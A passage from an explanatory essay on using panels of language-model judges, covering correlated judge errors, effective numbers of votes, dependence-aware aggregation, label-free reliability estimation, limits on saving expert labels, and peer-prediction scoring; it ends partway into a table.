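Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often language models share mistakes by having nine of them judge pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair, 100 people had already chosen a label, and their most common choice served as the reference label for grading the models.

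The nine models came from seven families, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Kohli took 1,000 items each from MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, with equal numbers of items on which people disagreed a little, moderately and a lot. MNLI and SNLI contain sentence pairs like those above, and in AlphaNLI the judge picks which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. Kohli also gave the panel 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot responses and the right choice is fixed in advance.

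| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of errors | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes of the nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote is right | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge is right | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent panel is right | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The effective votes come from the earlier formula for correlated judges. With an average correlation of 0.39, the limit is 2.6 effective votes, however many similar judges join the panel. Five of the nine judges already provide 1.96 effective votes on average.

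To simulate an independent panel, Kohli estimated how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. The simulation then drew each judge's vote at random from these error rates. On MNLI, the simulated majority was correct about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real majority.

Kohli attributes only 6.8% of this gap to difficulty that the judges share, or 13.5% when the simulation uses ten levels of difficulty instead of three. But Kohli measures difficulty by human disagreement, so a sentence pair that people find obvious counts as easy even if every model misreads it. Much of the remaining gap may therefore come from items that are hard only for models.

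All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%), whereas nine independent judges who agreed would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The panel's unanimous verdicts were about as reliable as agreement between two independent judges with its average accuracy of 67.5%. Two such judges would be right about 90% of the time when they agreed, assuming that the three labels are equally common and mistakes are evenly spread.

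Some of the shared mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity can't explain the whole result. All nine judges missed the reference label on 51 MNLI items, and on 22 of these no label had the support of half the people. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes, and on RewardBench, where the answers are fixed, it had even fewer.

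Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the models' output left the effective number on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### How do people compare?

Kohli estimates that ten human labels amount to 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. These figures correspond to error correlations of 0.08 to 0.16, far below the models' correlations.

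The comparison favours people because the reference label is the most common human answer. If most people misread a sentence, that misreading becomes the label, and a model that reads the sentence correctly is marked wrong. The data therefore can't reveal errors that most people share, the kind that create an error floor for majority voting. Kohli also drew the ten labels at random from the 100 for each item, so the figures don't describe ten particular people with their own habits. The results support the narrower claim that models depart from the usual human answer together more often than individual people do.

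*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a somewhat higher figure for models. Its panel of ten open-weight model judges is equivalent to 3.5 independent judges on its main data and 3.4 on the UltraFeedback dataset. The paper also shows how shared errors distort statistical tests. In samples of 100 pairs of responses, a test that counted every vote as a separate observation found a significant preference for the better responses in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once. The preference was real, but the first test overstated the evidence for it.

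### Different companies, similar mistakes

Choosing judges from different companies may help only slightly. In Kohli's MNLI results, the errors of two models from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with only the best judge from each family had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel.

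Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in a much larger collection of models. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. On Helm, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, with 349 models and usually more options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. The errors of a panel of more accurate judges may therefore be more correlated.

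The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. It leaves out how often both are wrong on the same question, so it is not an error correlation. Models that err independently could produce a similar figure. If three quarters of the wrong answers to each question go to one tempting option and the rest are split evenly between the other two, such models will agree on 59% of the questions they both get wrong. Kohli's correlations are better evidence that models fail on the same items. Agreement on a wrong option still matters for voting, because the right answer needs fewer votes to win when the wrong votes are scattered.

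Shared errors also distort scores when one model grades others by comparing their answers with its own. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions, a weaker model is right on 60%, and the weaker model is wrong wherever the judge is. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions that both miss, the judge will mark 72% of the weaker model's answers as correct. With the same rate of agreement on shared misses, a stronger model that is right on 90% of questions, including all those the judge gets right, will score only 86%. Kim and colleagues observed judges inflating the accuracy of weaker models and understating that of stronger ones.

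### Can better weights recover another vote?

Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent perspective from about 2.2 effective votes. But the effective number of votes measures only the variance of an equally weighted average, so it does not limit the information an aggregator can extract. The data processing inequality sets that limit at I(Y;J), the information that all the votes carry jointly, which can be high when the effective number is low.

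Changing the judges' weights can make a panel more accurate. Suppose seven of nine judges always give the same verdict, the other two err independently of them and of each other, and each judge is right 80% of the time. The average correlation is 0.58, so the formula gives 1.6 effective votes. A majority vote always follows the seven identical judges, so it is right 80% of the time. If each of those seven gets one seventh of a vote, the panel works like three independent judges and is right 89.6% of the time.

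Real judges are not exact copies, and the correlations in Kohli's panel lie between 0.16 and 0.60, so reweighting probably has less to offer there, though how much less has to be measured. RewardBench shows the two responses in random order, so the target holds about one bit. The best judge is wrong 4.5% of the time, and by Fano's inequality its verdict leaves at most 0.265 bits of uncertainty. The nine votes together therefore carry between 0.735 bits and about one bit, and the effective number of votes doesn't narrow this range. The majority verdict carries about 0.62 bits if it errs equally often in both directions.

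Kohli also tested three ways of improving on majority voting:

- The Dawid-Skene method, which needs no reference labels, raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. This closed 10.5% of the gap to the simulated independent panel and is the source of the paper's claim that standard methods close at most 11%. On MNLI, the same method lowered accuracy to 70.7%.
- Weighting each judge by its accuracy changed almost nothing.
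- Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%. Kohli considers this method too unstable to count towards the 11%.

The failure of accuracy weights is weak evidence about weighting in general. The judges' accuracies on MNLI range from 64% to 72%, so with weights proportional to accuracy, any five judges outweigh any four. The weights can therefore change the result only by breaking ties. On AlphaNLI and RewardBench, where nine judges can't tie, accuracy weighting scored exactly the same as majority voting.

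Following only the best judge is also a form of weighting, since it puts all the weight on one judge. It closes 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench, but does slightly worse than the majority on MNLI. Kohli points out that finding the best judge requires reference labels, but the accuracy weights and the correlation weights use such labels too. The 11% therefore describes the methods Kohli counted and is not a limit on what weights can achieve.

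### An aggregator that models dependence

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, build an aggregator for judges who share mistakes. It uses the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms tend to line up with each other. With J = 1 for "yes" and J = 0 for "no", the probability of a set of votes when the truth is y is proportional to

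exp(Σ hⱼ Jⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖ Jⱼ Jₖ)

The second sum runs over all pairs of judges. The number hⱼ controls how readily judge j says "yes", and the coupling Wⱼₖ controls how strongly judges j and k tend to say "yes" together. Both can depend on whether the answer is correct, so two judges may give similar verdicts on correct answers but not on incorrect ones.

Bayes' theorem then gives the log-odds that the true answer is "yes":

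b₀ + Σ aⱼ Jⱼ + Σ bⱼₖ Jⱼ Jₖ

Here aⱼ and bⱼₖ are the differences between the values of hⱼ and Wⱼₖ for a true "yes" and a true "no", and b₀ includes the prior odds. If the couplings are the same for both answers, every bⱼₖ is zero and the rule is a weighted vote. Its weights still differ from those for independent judges because they account for redundancy. In the panel with seven identical judges, each of the seven would get one seventh of an independent judge's weight.

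If the couplings between judges differ for correct and incorrect answers, the pattern of agreement is itself evidence about the truth. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that this pattern can be decisive even when each vote carries no information on its own. In an extreme version of their example, nine judges toss separate coins when an answer is incorrect and all copy a single coin toss when it is correct. Each judge is right half the time on both kinds of answer, and the panel has 1.8 effective votes. But if any judges disagree, the answer must be incorrect, and if they are unanimous, whether for or against, it is almost certainly correct. When correct and incorrect answers are equally likely, this rule is right 99.8% of the time.

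They prove a similar result for judges who are better than chance. Suppose nine judges each independently approve incorrect answers 30% of the time. On 80% of correct answers, each judge has a 95% chance of approving, but on the other 20% something misleads the panel and the chance is 5%. The panel has 2.4 effective votes, and majority voting is wrong 14.9% of the time. The best rule accepts an answer if at least seven judges approve it or none do, and is wrong 6.3% of the time. No weighted vote can implement this rule, because it accepts at both extremes and rejects in between.

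These panels are artificial, so tests with real judges are needed to show whether the model is useful in practice. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested it on three yes/no tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is factually accurate. Their method learns from the votes alone, without reference labels, by alternating between estimating the true answers and adjusting the model to fit those estimates. The table gives the accuracies they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

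| Task | Weighted vote that assumes independence | Ising model, same couplings for both answers | Ising model, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

On relevance, the full model cuts the error rate from 18.0% to 8.8%. The simpler model in the middle column, which uses a weighted vote, achieves most of this improvement, so better weights can help a real panel a great deal. Separate couplings add about one point on the first two tasks and lose half a point on the third. They also increase the number of fields and couplings for a panel of ten judges from 65 to 110.

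Bad estimates by the independent model do not fully explain the improvement. In the February 2026 preprint, which used six judges, plain majority voting was right on 80% of relevance items, 69% of comments and 60% of summaries. The weighted vote that assumed independence did slightly better, at 82%, 72% and 61%, and the full Ising model reached 90%, 79% and 68%.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

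Kohli measures how much of the gap to a hypothetical panel of independent judges a method closes, and compares the result with the best single judge. In their tables, Balasubramanian and colleagues compare aggregators only with each other. A nine-point gain over a weighted vote is useful, but an Ising model might achieve it by only matching the best single judge, which outperformed the majority vote on three of Kohli's four datasets. Such a model would still have a practical advantage, because it wouldn't need reference labels to identify the best judge.

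The tasks also differ in how much an aggregator can correct. Judges who answer yes/no questions can share a bias, such as calling too many comments toxic, and an aggregator can correct for it by requiring more "yes" votes. RewardBench presents the two responses in random order, so a bias towards one position is unrelated to which response is better, and there is less to correct. Kohli's other datasets also include many items on which people themselves disagree.

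Kohli didn't test a model with couplings that depend on the true answer. The correlation weights come closest, but they use one correlation for each pair of judges, whatever the true answer is. Running the Ising model on Kohli's votes would show whether the difference lies in the methods or in the panels. Until someone does this, Kohli's results are good evidence that common aggregation methods leave most of the gap open, but not that the votes contain no more information.

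### Are weak judges worth keeping?

A judge who is usually wrong can still help an aggregator that knows to reverse the judge's verdicts. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* builds on this point to argue against discarding weak judges when some labelled items are available for calibration. Calibration means adjusting the panel's stated probabilities to match how often it is right.

The paper scores probabilities by log-loss, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability given to the true answer. The lowest possible log-loss is the conditional entropy H(Y|J), in natural units instead of bits. An extra judge can't raise conditional entropy, so in theory a larger panel is never worse.

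The experiments cover four collections of paired responses, with panels of 38 to 174 judges. On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs, the three most accurate judges together picked the right response 80.3% of the time before calibration, compared with 73.9% for all 38 judges. After calibration, the full panel had a lower log-loss than the five most accurate judges (0.016 compared with 0.019). It also had a lower log-loss than the top five on the other three collections, with the biggest difference on RewardBench 2 (0.006 compared with 0.013). The paper therefore recommends a small panel of accurate judges for picking winners and the full panel for estimating how certain each choice is.

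These losses are surprisingly low. A plain majority vote on JudgeBench was wrong on 29.6% of pairs, yet its log-loss after calibration was 0.023, or 0.033 bits. Since the Bayes error is at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits, the best rule using the same vote share would be wrong on no more than 1.7% of pairs. Calibration only changes the probability assigned to each vote share, so it shouldn't turn such a weak signal into a nearly perfect one. Almost all pairs may have had the same label, for example because the better response was always entered first. Calibration could then predict that label whatever the votes were. If so, we can learn little about the value of weak judges from the differences between panels.

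The evidence on judges below chance is weaker still. The full panel beat the three, five or ten most accurate judges in every comparison but one, against the top ten on LLMBar, a test of instruction following. That panel included two judges with accuracies of 41% and 45%. If their errors are symmetric, these judges carry only about 0.02 and 0.01 bits per item, so even small errors in estimating their reliability can outweigh what they add. The paper advises removing judges that are reliably below chance, although its theorem implies that one should reverse their verdicts.

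### Why "at least one judge is right" is not a ceiling

Another way to estimate how much information a panel carries is to count the questions that at least one member answers correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) did this for 15 models and 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5% of them and a majority vote on 84.3%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the gap between 98.4% and 84.3% to correlated errors and concludes that the models collectively have the answer but no unsupervised rule can recover it.

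The 98.4% figure doesn't show that the panel knows anything. Each question has four options, so at least one of 15 people guessing at random will be right 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of the time. Their answers contain no information about the truth, so no aggregator could be right more than 25% of the time if the correct option is equally likely to be in any position. Reaching 98.4% by choosing a model for each question requires knowing which model to trust on that question, and the answers may not show this.

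The best achievable accuracy is at least 90.5%, because an aggregator can always follow Gemini. Its exact value depends on the Bayes error for the 15 answers together, which the study doesn't estimate. Manrique and colleagues tested only majority voting, so they can't rule out a better unsupervised rule. Majority voting's accuracy was almost ten percentage points above the models' average of 74.6%, but it lost to the best model, partly because it gave an equal vote to the weakest model, which had an accuracy of 57.7%.

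### Giving the same judges better evidence

When judges share a gap in their knowledge, a source that fills it can help more than another vote. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and changed a number in 300 and a name in another 300. Three small language models then had to accept or reject each claim from memory.

The judges tended to miss the same changes. The correlation between their misses was 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. All three accepted a false number 3.1 times as often as independent judges would have, and a false name 18.1 times as often. The ratios differ despite similar correlations because they also depend on how often each judge misses a change. All three judges can miss the same change at most 4 times as often as independent judges would if each misses half the changes, and at most 25 times as often if each misses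 20%.

Zhou and Lin then gave the same judges a trusted reference text for each claim, and the judges no longer unanimously accepted any false claims. The references gave the judges information about the claims that their earlier votes didn't contain. This was a best case, since each reference was known to be relevant and correct. With references from an ordinary text search, the panel accepted fewer false claims than it did without references, but it also rejected more true ones.

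## What can be learned when the judges' reliability is unknown?

The Bayes error is calculated for an aggregator that knows how often each judge errs and how the judges' errors depend on one another, but many evaluators have only the verdicts. With the earlier panel, which had accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, such an evaluator doesn't know which judge to weight most. In some cases it can't even tell whether to follow the judges' verdicts or reverse them.

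Suppose three independent judges mark exam answers that are equally likely to be right or wrong. If each judge is correct 80% of the time, they are unanimous on 52% of answers and split on 48%. If each is wrong 80% of the time, every pattern of votes is exactly as common as before, so we can't tell from the votes which panel we have, however many answers it marks. Majority voting is wrong on 10.4% of answers with the good panel and 89.6% with the bad one. Any rule for combining the votes that has error rate e with one panel has error rate 1 − e with the other, so no rule can guarantee an error rate below 50%.

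The same panel marks the whole exam in this example, so the evaluator lacks at most one bit of information, which is whether that panel is good or bad. With 1,000 answers, the votes still carry at least 593 of the 594 bits about the answer key that they would carry if the evaluator knew which panel it had. But the missing bit affects every answer. One answer with a known mark could be almost enough to identify the panel, because if all three judges mark it correctly, the odds are 64 to 1 that the panel is the good one (assuming both panels were equally likely beforehand).

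### How agreement reveals accuracy

If the judges are better than chance on average, an evaluator can estimate each one's accuracy without an answer key. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, show how to do this with three or more judges. They define a judge's reliability as θ = 2p − 1, where p is the judge's accuracy. Reliability is 1 for a judge who is always right, 0 for one who guesses at random and −1 for one who is always wrong.

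Write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, for both truth and verdicts. Each verdict is then the truth multiplied by +1 if the judge is right and by −1 if the judge is wrong. When two verdicts on the same item are multiplied together, the truth appears twice and cancels out, because its square is always 1. The average of this product, C, is the share of items on which the judges agree minus the share on which they disagree. If their mistakes are independent,

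C₁₂ = θ₁ × θ₂

Three judges give three such equations for three unknown reliabilities, and the solution for the first judge is

θ₁² = C₁₂ × C₁₃ / C₂₃

Suppose three judges are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, so their reliabilities are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The first and second judges agree on 66% of items, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 54%, which gives agreement correlations of 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. An evaluator who sees only these correlations can calculate the square of the first judge's reliability, θ₁² = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64. That judge's reliability is therefore 0.8 and accuracy 90%. The same calculation recovers the other two accuracies.

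The rate at which two judges agree is not enough to determine how reliable each one is. If they agree on 68% of items, both may be right 80% of the time, or one may always be right and the other 68% of the time. Even with three judges, the square root that gives a judge's reliability could be −0.8 instead of 0.8, as in the mirror-image panel. Bonald and Combes exclude that panel by assuming that the reliabilities add up to more than zero.

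Their model also assumes that "yes" and "no" items are equally likely and that each judge has the same error rate on both. The Dawid-Skene model gives each judge a full table of error rates and is harder to fit. Tensor methods, which use the votes of three judges at a time, are guaranteed to recover these tables, but *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* describes the amount of data they need as a hurdle.

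### How many items does this take?

The formula divides by a correlation that may be close to zero, so the estimate can be very noisy. With 10,000 items, the estimated accuracy of the judge that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, which is as precise as checking that judge against about 155 known answers. The estimate is much more precise when the other judges are more accurate. If all three judges are right 80% of the time, the same 10,000 items give a standard error of 0.6 points, equivalent to checking a judge against about 4,300 known answers.

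Bonald and Combes proved a lower bound on this cost for any method. For each judge, take the two most reliable other judges (ignoring signs) and the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Let a be the smallest of these values across the panel, and let α be the share of items that each judge answers. In the hardest case, some reliability will be wrong by at least ε, with probability at least δ, unless the number of items exceeds

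(1/512) × (1 − a) / (α² a⁴ ε²) × ln(1/4δ)

The fourth power of a matters most. The 90%, 70% and 60% panel has a = 0.28 and the three 80% judges have a = 0.6, so a⁴ differs by a factor of 20, while the variances of the two estimates above differ by a factor of about 15. However, the constant is very loose. For the weaker panel, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 5%, the bound is only about 140 items, but the formula based on agreement gives about 36,000 to estimate the 90% judge's reliability that well.

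As printed, the theorem applies this bound to every panel, which can't be right, because a method that always reports the same reliabilities makes no error on a panel that has those reliabilities. The proof compares two panels that are hard to tell apart, and it supports the bound for at least one of them.

Li, Mohajer and Touri (2025), in *On the Lower Bound of Minimax Error for Crowdsourcing*, extend the result to a broader set of panels. They show that with a large enough number of items T, the probability of an error of at least 1/√T stays above a fixed positive constant, whatever the method. They also prove a local version, which applies to all panels whose reliabilities lie within a distance r of any given panel's. Once T is at least 4/r², some panel in that range has reliabilities that no method can estimate with an error that shrinks faster than 1/√T. So even an evaluator who roughly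 knows the reliabilities must collect about four times as many items to halve the error.

Identifying which judges are below chance can also be difficult. In one of Bonald and Combes's simulations, 50 judges each answered about a quarter of 10,000 items. Two were right 95% of the time, two were wrong 95% of the time, and the other 46 were right 51% of the time. The first two pairs contradict each other, and only the answers of the other 46 can indicate which pair to trust. Majority voting was wrong on 47.2% of items. A version of the expectation-maximization method that Dawid and Skene introduced was wrong on 40.4%. Bonald and Combes's method was wrong on 19.2%, close to the 18.1% for a weighted vote that used the true reliabilities.

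Results on real data were much more mixed, with Bonald and Combes's method beating majority voting on three of six datasets and losing on the other three. It cut the error rate from 14% to 3% on the Web dataset but raised it from 10% to 38% on RTE, where workers judge whether one text implies another. The average worker had labelled 88 items in Web and 49 in RTE, which may explain part of the difference. An evaluator with few verdicts per judge may do better by counting votes equally than by estimating weights.

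### When agreement is mistaken for accuracy

The method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it fails badly when judges copy each other. If three judges always agree, every agreement correlation is 1 and the formula rates all three as perfect, even if a coin toss decides their shared verdict each time.

A single judge that copies another can ruin the estimates. Suppose two identical judges are right 60% of the time, and an independent third judge is right 80% of the time. The correlation between the copies is 1, and each has a correlation of 0.12 with the third judge. The formula then estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and the third judge's at 56%. An aggregator that used these estimates would always follow the copies and be wrong on 40% of items, twice the third judge's error rate.

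With enough independent judges on the panel, an evaluator could notice that these two agree more than their correlations with the other judges can explain. A mistake that the whole panel shares may not be detectable this way. In the earlier example with deceptive exam answers, judges who are right on 87.5% of ordinary answers and 12.5% of deceptive ones agree with each other on 78% of both kinds. The formula therefore gives every judge an accuracy of 87.5% instead of 80%. More judges or more answers won't correct this, because independent judges with 87.5% accuracy would produce exactly the same pattern of votes if they were asked whether each answer looks correct, and the evaluator can't tell from the votes whether the judges are identifying answers that are correct or answers that look correct.

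An evaluator that knows every judge's accuracy can still go wrong if it doesn't know how the judges' mistakes are related. Suppose three judges are each right on 60% of items, and on every item either all three are right or exactly two are wrong. The majority is then right on only 40% of items, which is worse than any single judge. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a general result of this kind for agents who state calibrated probabilities on yes/no questions. Any fixed rule for combining those probabilities into a decision will sometimes do worse than the least accurate agent, unless it essentially always defers to the same agent.

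### Can one question be settled without a track record?

Estimating judges' reliability from their agreement takes many items, but sometimes there is only one question and the evaluator knows nothing about the people who answer it. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) shows that in this case votes and stated confidence can't guarantee the right answer, even when they come from an unlimited crowd of ideally rational people.

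The proof uses two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In the model, everyone starts from the same prior odds and knows how common "yes" votes would be if each answer were correct. Each person's private evidence determines their vote.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
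| Odds before private evidence | 7 to 5 for yes | 2 to 1 for no |
| "Yes" votes if yes is correct | 95.2% | 66.7% |
| "Yes" votes if no is correct | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| Actual "yes" votes | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Average prediction of "yes" votes | 81.0% | 41.7% |

The votes and confidences are identical for both questions, so any rule based only on them must give the same answer to both and get one wrong. The predictions in the last row differ. Prelec and colleagues therefore ask people to predict how others will vote, and they choose the answer that gets more votes than predicted. For Philadelphia, "yes" gets 66.7% of the votes when people expected 81.0%, so "no" is the "surprisingly popular" answer. For Columbia, "yes" gets more votes than predicted.

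The rule works because nobody in the model knows for certain which answer is correct. Each person's prediction of an answer's vote share is a weighted average of the share it would get if correct and the share it would get if incorrect, so the average prediction lies between the two. As long as an answer gets more votes when it is correct than when it is incorrect, the correct answer will get a larger share of a large crowd's votes than the average prediction.

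Across 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items for which people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than votes weighted by confidence. The reduction relative to majority voting ranged from 48% on state capitals to 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted splits near 50:50.

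Art prices show why the extra question helps. Most art is cheap, so people who don't recognise a work tend to guess low. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority vote of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Voting counts the shared knowledge that most art is cheap once for every voter. The predictions show how much of the vote comes from this knowledge, and using them in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

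None of this contradicts the data processing inequality, since the predictions are a second source of information. If the shared evidence is misleading, the rule still gives the wrong answer, as Prelec and colleagues acknowledge. In Dietrich and List's terms, it can recover the ideal reading of the evidence but not the truth. Respondents also have to do more, especially when there are many possible answers. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method to rankings, where a full prediction would need a percentage for every possible order. Five alternatives have 120 possible orders, so the extension uses partial votes and predictions.

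### Ranking models when nobody knows the right answers

People who evaluate language models often want to know only which model is better. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, ask when judge models can establish this without any true labels. They assume that a judge has the same error rates for every model it grades. With yes/no grades, the share of answers the judge approves then rises linearly with the share that are correct, as long as the judge is more likely to approve a correct answer than an incorrect one. The judge therefore ranks the models correctly, although their actual scores remain unknown.

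With three or more grades, even the models' ranking can be impossible to determine. Suppose a judge gives 20% of model A's answers a 1, 60% a 2 and 20% a 3, while model B's percentages are 33%, 30% and 37%. If the judge never errs, B is better, averaging 2.04 to A's 2.00. But if the judge is harsh and gives a 1 to a quarter of the answers that deserve a 2, A is better, averaging 2.20 to B's 2.14. Both explanations fit the grades perfectly, so having the judge grade more answers won't show which is correct.

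Vossler and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian model that includes uncertainty about the judge's error table. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini grade 19 models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The method's ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the true ranking, compared with 0.72 for simple averages of the grades. On MMLU-Pro, however, the correlations were 0.82 for the same version of the method and 0.83 for simple averages. The method more clearly improved the uncertainty estimates. On GPQA, 85% of its 95% intervals contained the true rank, compared with 72% of standard bootstrap intervals.

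The assumption that a judge treats all models alike can fail completely when the models are better than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly and grades other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A is right on 85% and model B on 95%, and both are right whenever the judge is. They disagree with the judge only when they are right and it is wrong, so the judge gives A 95% and B 85%. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that this kind of judge always reverses the ranking of strictly better models.

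### How many true labels can a judge save?

Expert labels can correct such errors. As in the earlier example of estimating a failure rate, experts score a small random sample, and a judge scores both that sample and a much larger one. The evaluator can then take the judge's average on the large sample and add the average of expert score minus judge score on the small one. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The result is unbiased however bad the judge is, but a bad judge makes it noisy. A refined version therefore gives the judge's scores less weight when they are less informative.

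Let ρ be the correlation between the expert's scores and the judge's. With unlimited judge scores and the best weight, each expert label is worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels used without a judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better, as long as it treats the judge as a black box. They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the experts on at least 50% of answers but no more often than the model is right. Such a judge can therefore at most halve the number of expert labels needed, no matter how many answers it scores.

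The factor of two is easiest to see with a very accurate model. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time, so 10,000 answers contain 100 failures, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. The judge is most useful if it flags all 100 failures and wrongly flags 100 good answers. The 9,800 unflagged answers are certain to be good, and each of the 200 flagged ones has an even chance of being a failure. Before the judge's verdict, the variance of an expert's score is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. After it, the average variance is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, or about half. Estimating the failure rate with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 200 expert labels with this judge and 396 without. The saving is smaller for a less accurate model. Dorner and colleagues' proof implies a factor of at most 1.8 if the model is right 90% of the time.

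A judge that agrees closely with experts may still not reduce the number of expert labels needed. For the 99% model, a judge that rejects one answer in a hundred at random agrees with the experts on 98% of answers and reports the right failure rate on average. But its verdicts are unrelated to which answers failed, so it saves no labels. The judge that reversed the ranking above is almost as unhelpful. Dorner and colleagues show that when a strictly better model answers yes/no questions, an expert label combined with a judge of that kind is worth at most 1.125 expert labels used without it.

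The theorem assumes that the evaluator must learn the judge's error rates afresh for each model. If the evaluator already knew these rates, the formula for correcting a reported failure rate would give an accurate estimate without new expert labels. Expert labels for older models could supply the rates, but only if the judge's error rates are the same for the new model, which is doubtful when the new model is better than the judge. The theorem also assumes that experts label a random sample.

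Dorner and colleagues measured ρ for language models from 2023 and 2024 and calculated the best possible factor to see how much judges could save in practice. On MMLU, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was always below two when GPT-4 judged on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot responses. Dividing MMLU into its 57 subjects made little difference, and when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in only six subjects. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes/no verdict raised the factor in every case, but it remained below two when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

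A judge that is better than the model can save far more expert labels. If the judge's error rate is a fraction f of the model's, Dorner and colleagues' bound rises from 2 to 2/f. For a model that fails 20% of the time and a judge that errs on 2% of its answers, the bound is 20. If the judge is equally likely to err on good and bad answers, each expert label is actually worth about 8.5 labels used without the judge. A judge can be better than the model when a strong model grades a cheap one, when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge.

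The theorem also applies when the judge is a panel, because it concerns only the verdict that the evaluator uses. With enough independent judges, the panel would become more accurate than the model, but shared mistakes can prevent this. For example, the earlier panels of 80%-accurate judges with a latent correlation of 0.5 had an error floor of 11.7%. For a model that fails 10% of the time, the majority verdict of such a panel could at most halve the number of expert labels needed, however many judges it had.

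## Can judges be scored by information when there is no answer key?

Some judgements, such as whether a research paper is interesting, have no answer key. A judge who knows that nobody can check the verdicts may skip the reading and answer at random. Peer prediction discourages this by scoring each judge's reports against another judge's on the same items. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, trace the idea to a 2005 mechanism by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, which worked only if the organiser already knew how the judges' honest opinions were related.

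Paying judges for agreement doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 90% of exam answers are correct, and two judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. If both report honestly, they agree on 68% of answers. If one of them stops reading and approves everything, they agree on 74%, the share of answers the other judge approves.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, proposed paying for mutual information instead. Let J₁ and J₂ be the judges' honest verdicts and R₁ the first judge's report. If the first judge bases the report only on J₁, then J₂ → J₁ → R₁ is a chain, and the data processing inequality gives

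I(R₁;J₂) ≤ I(J₁;J₂)

The same argument works if the second judge distorts his verdicts too, so neither judge can gain by distorting them, whatever the other does. The table shows the scores for two 80% judges when correct and incorrect answers are equally common and the second judge is honest.

| What the first judge does | Agreement | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
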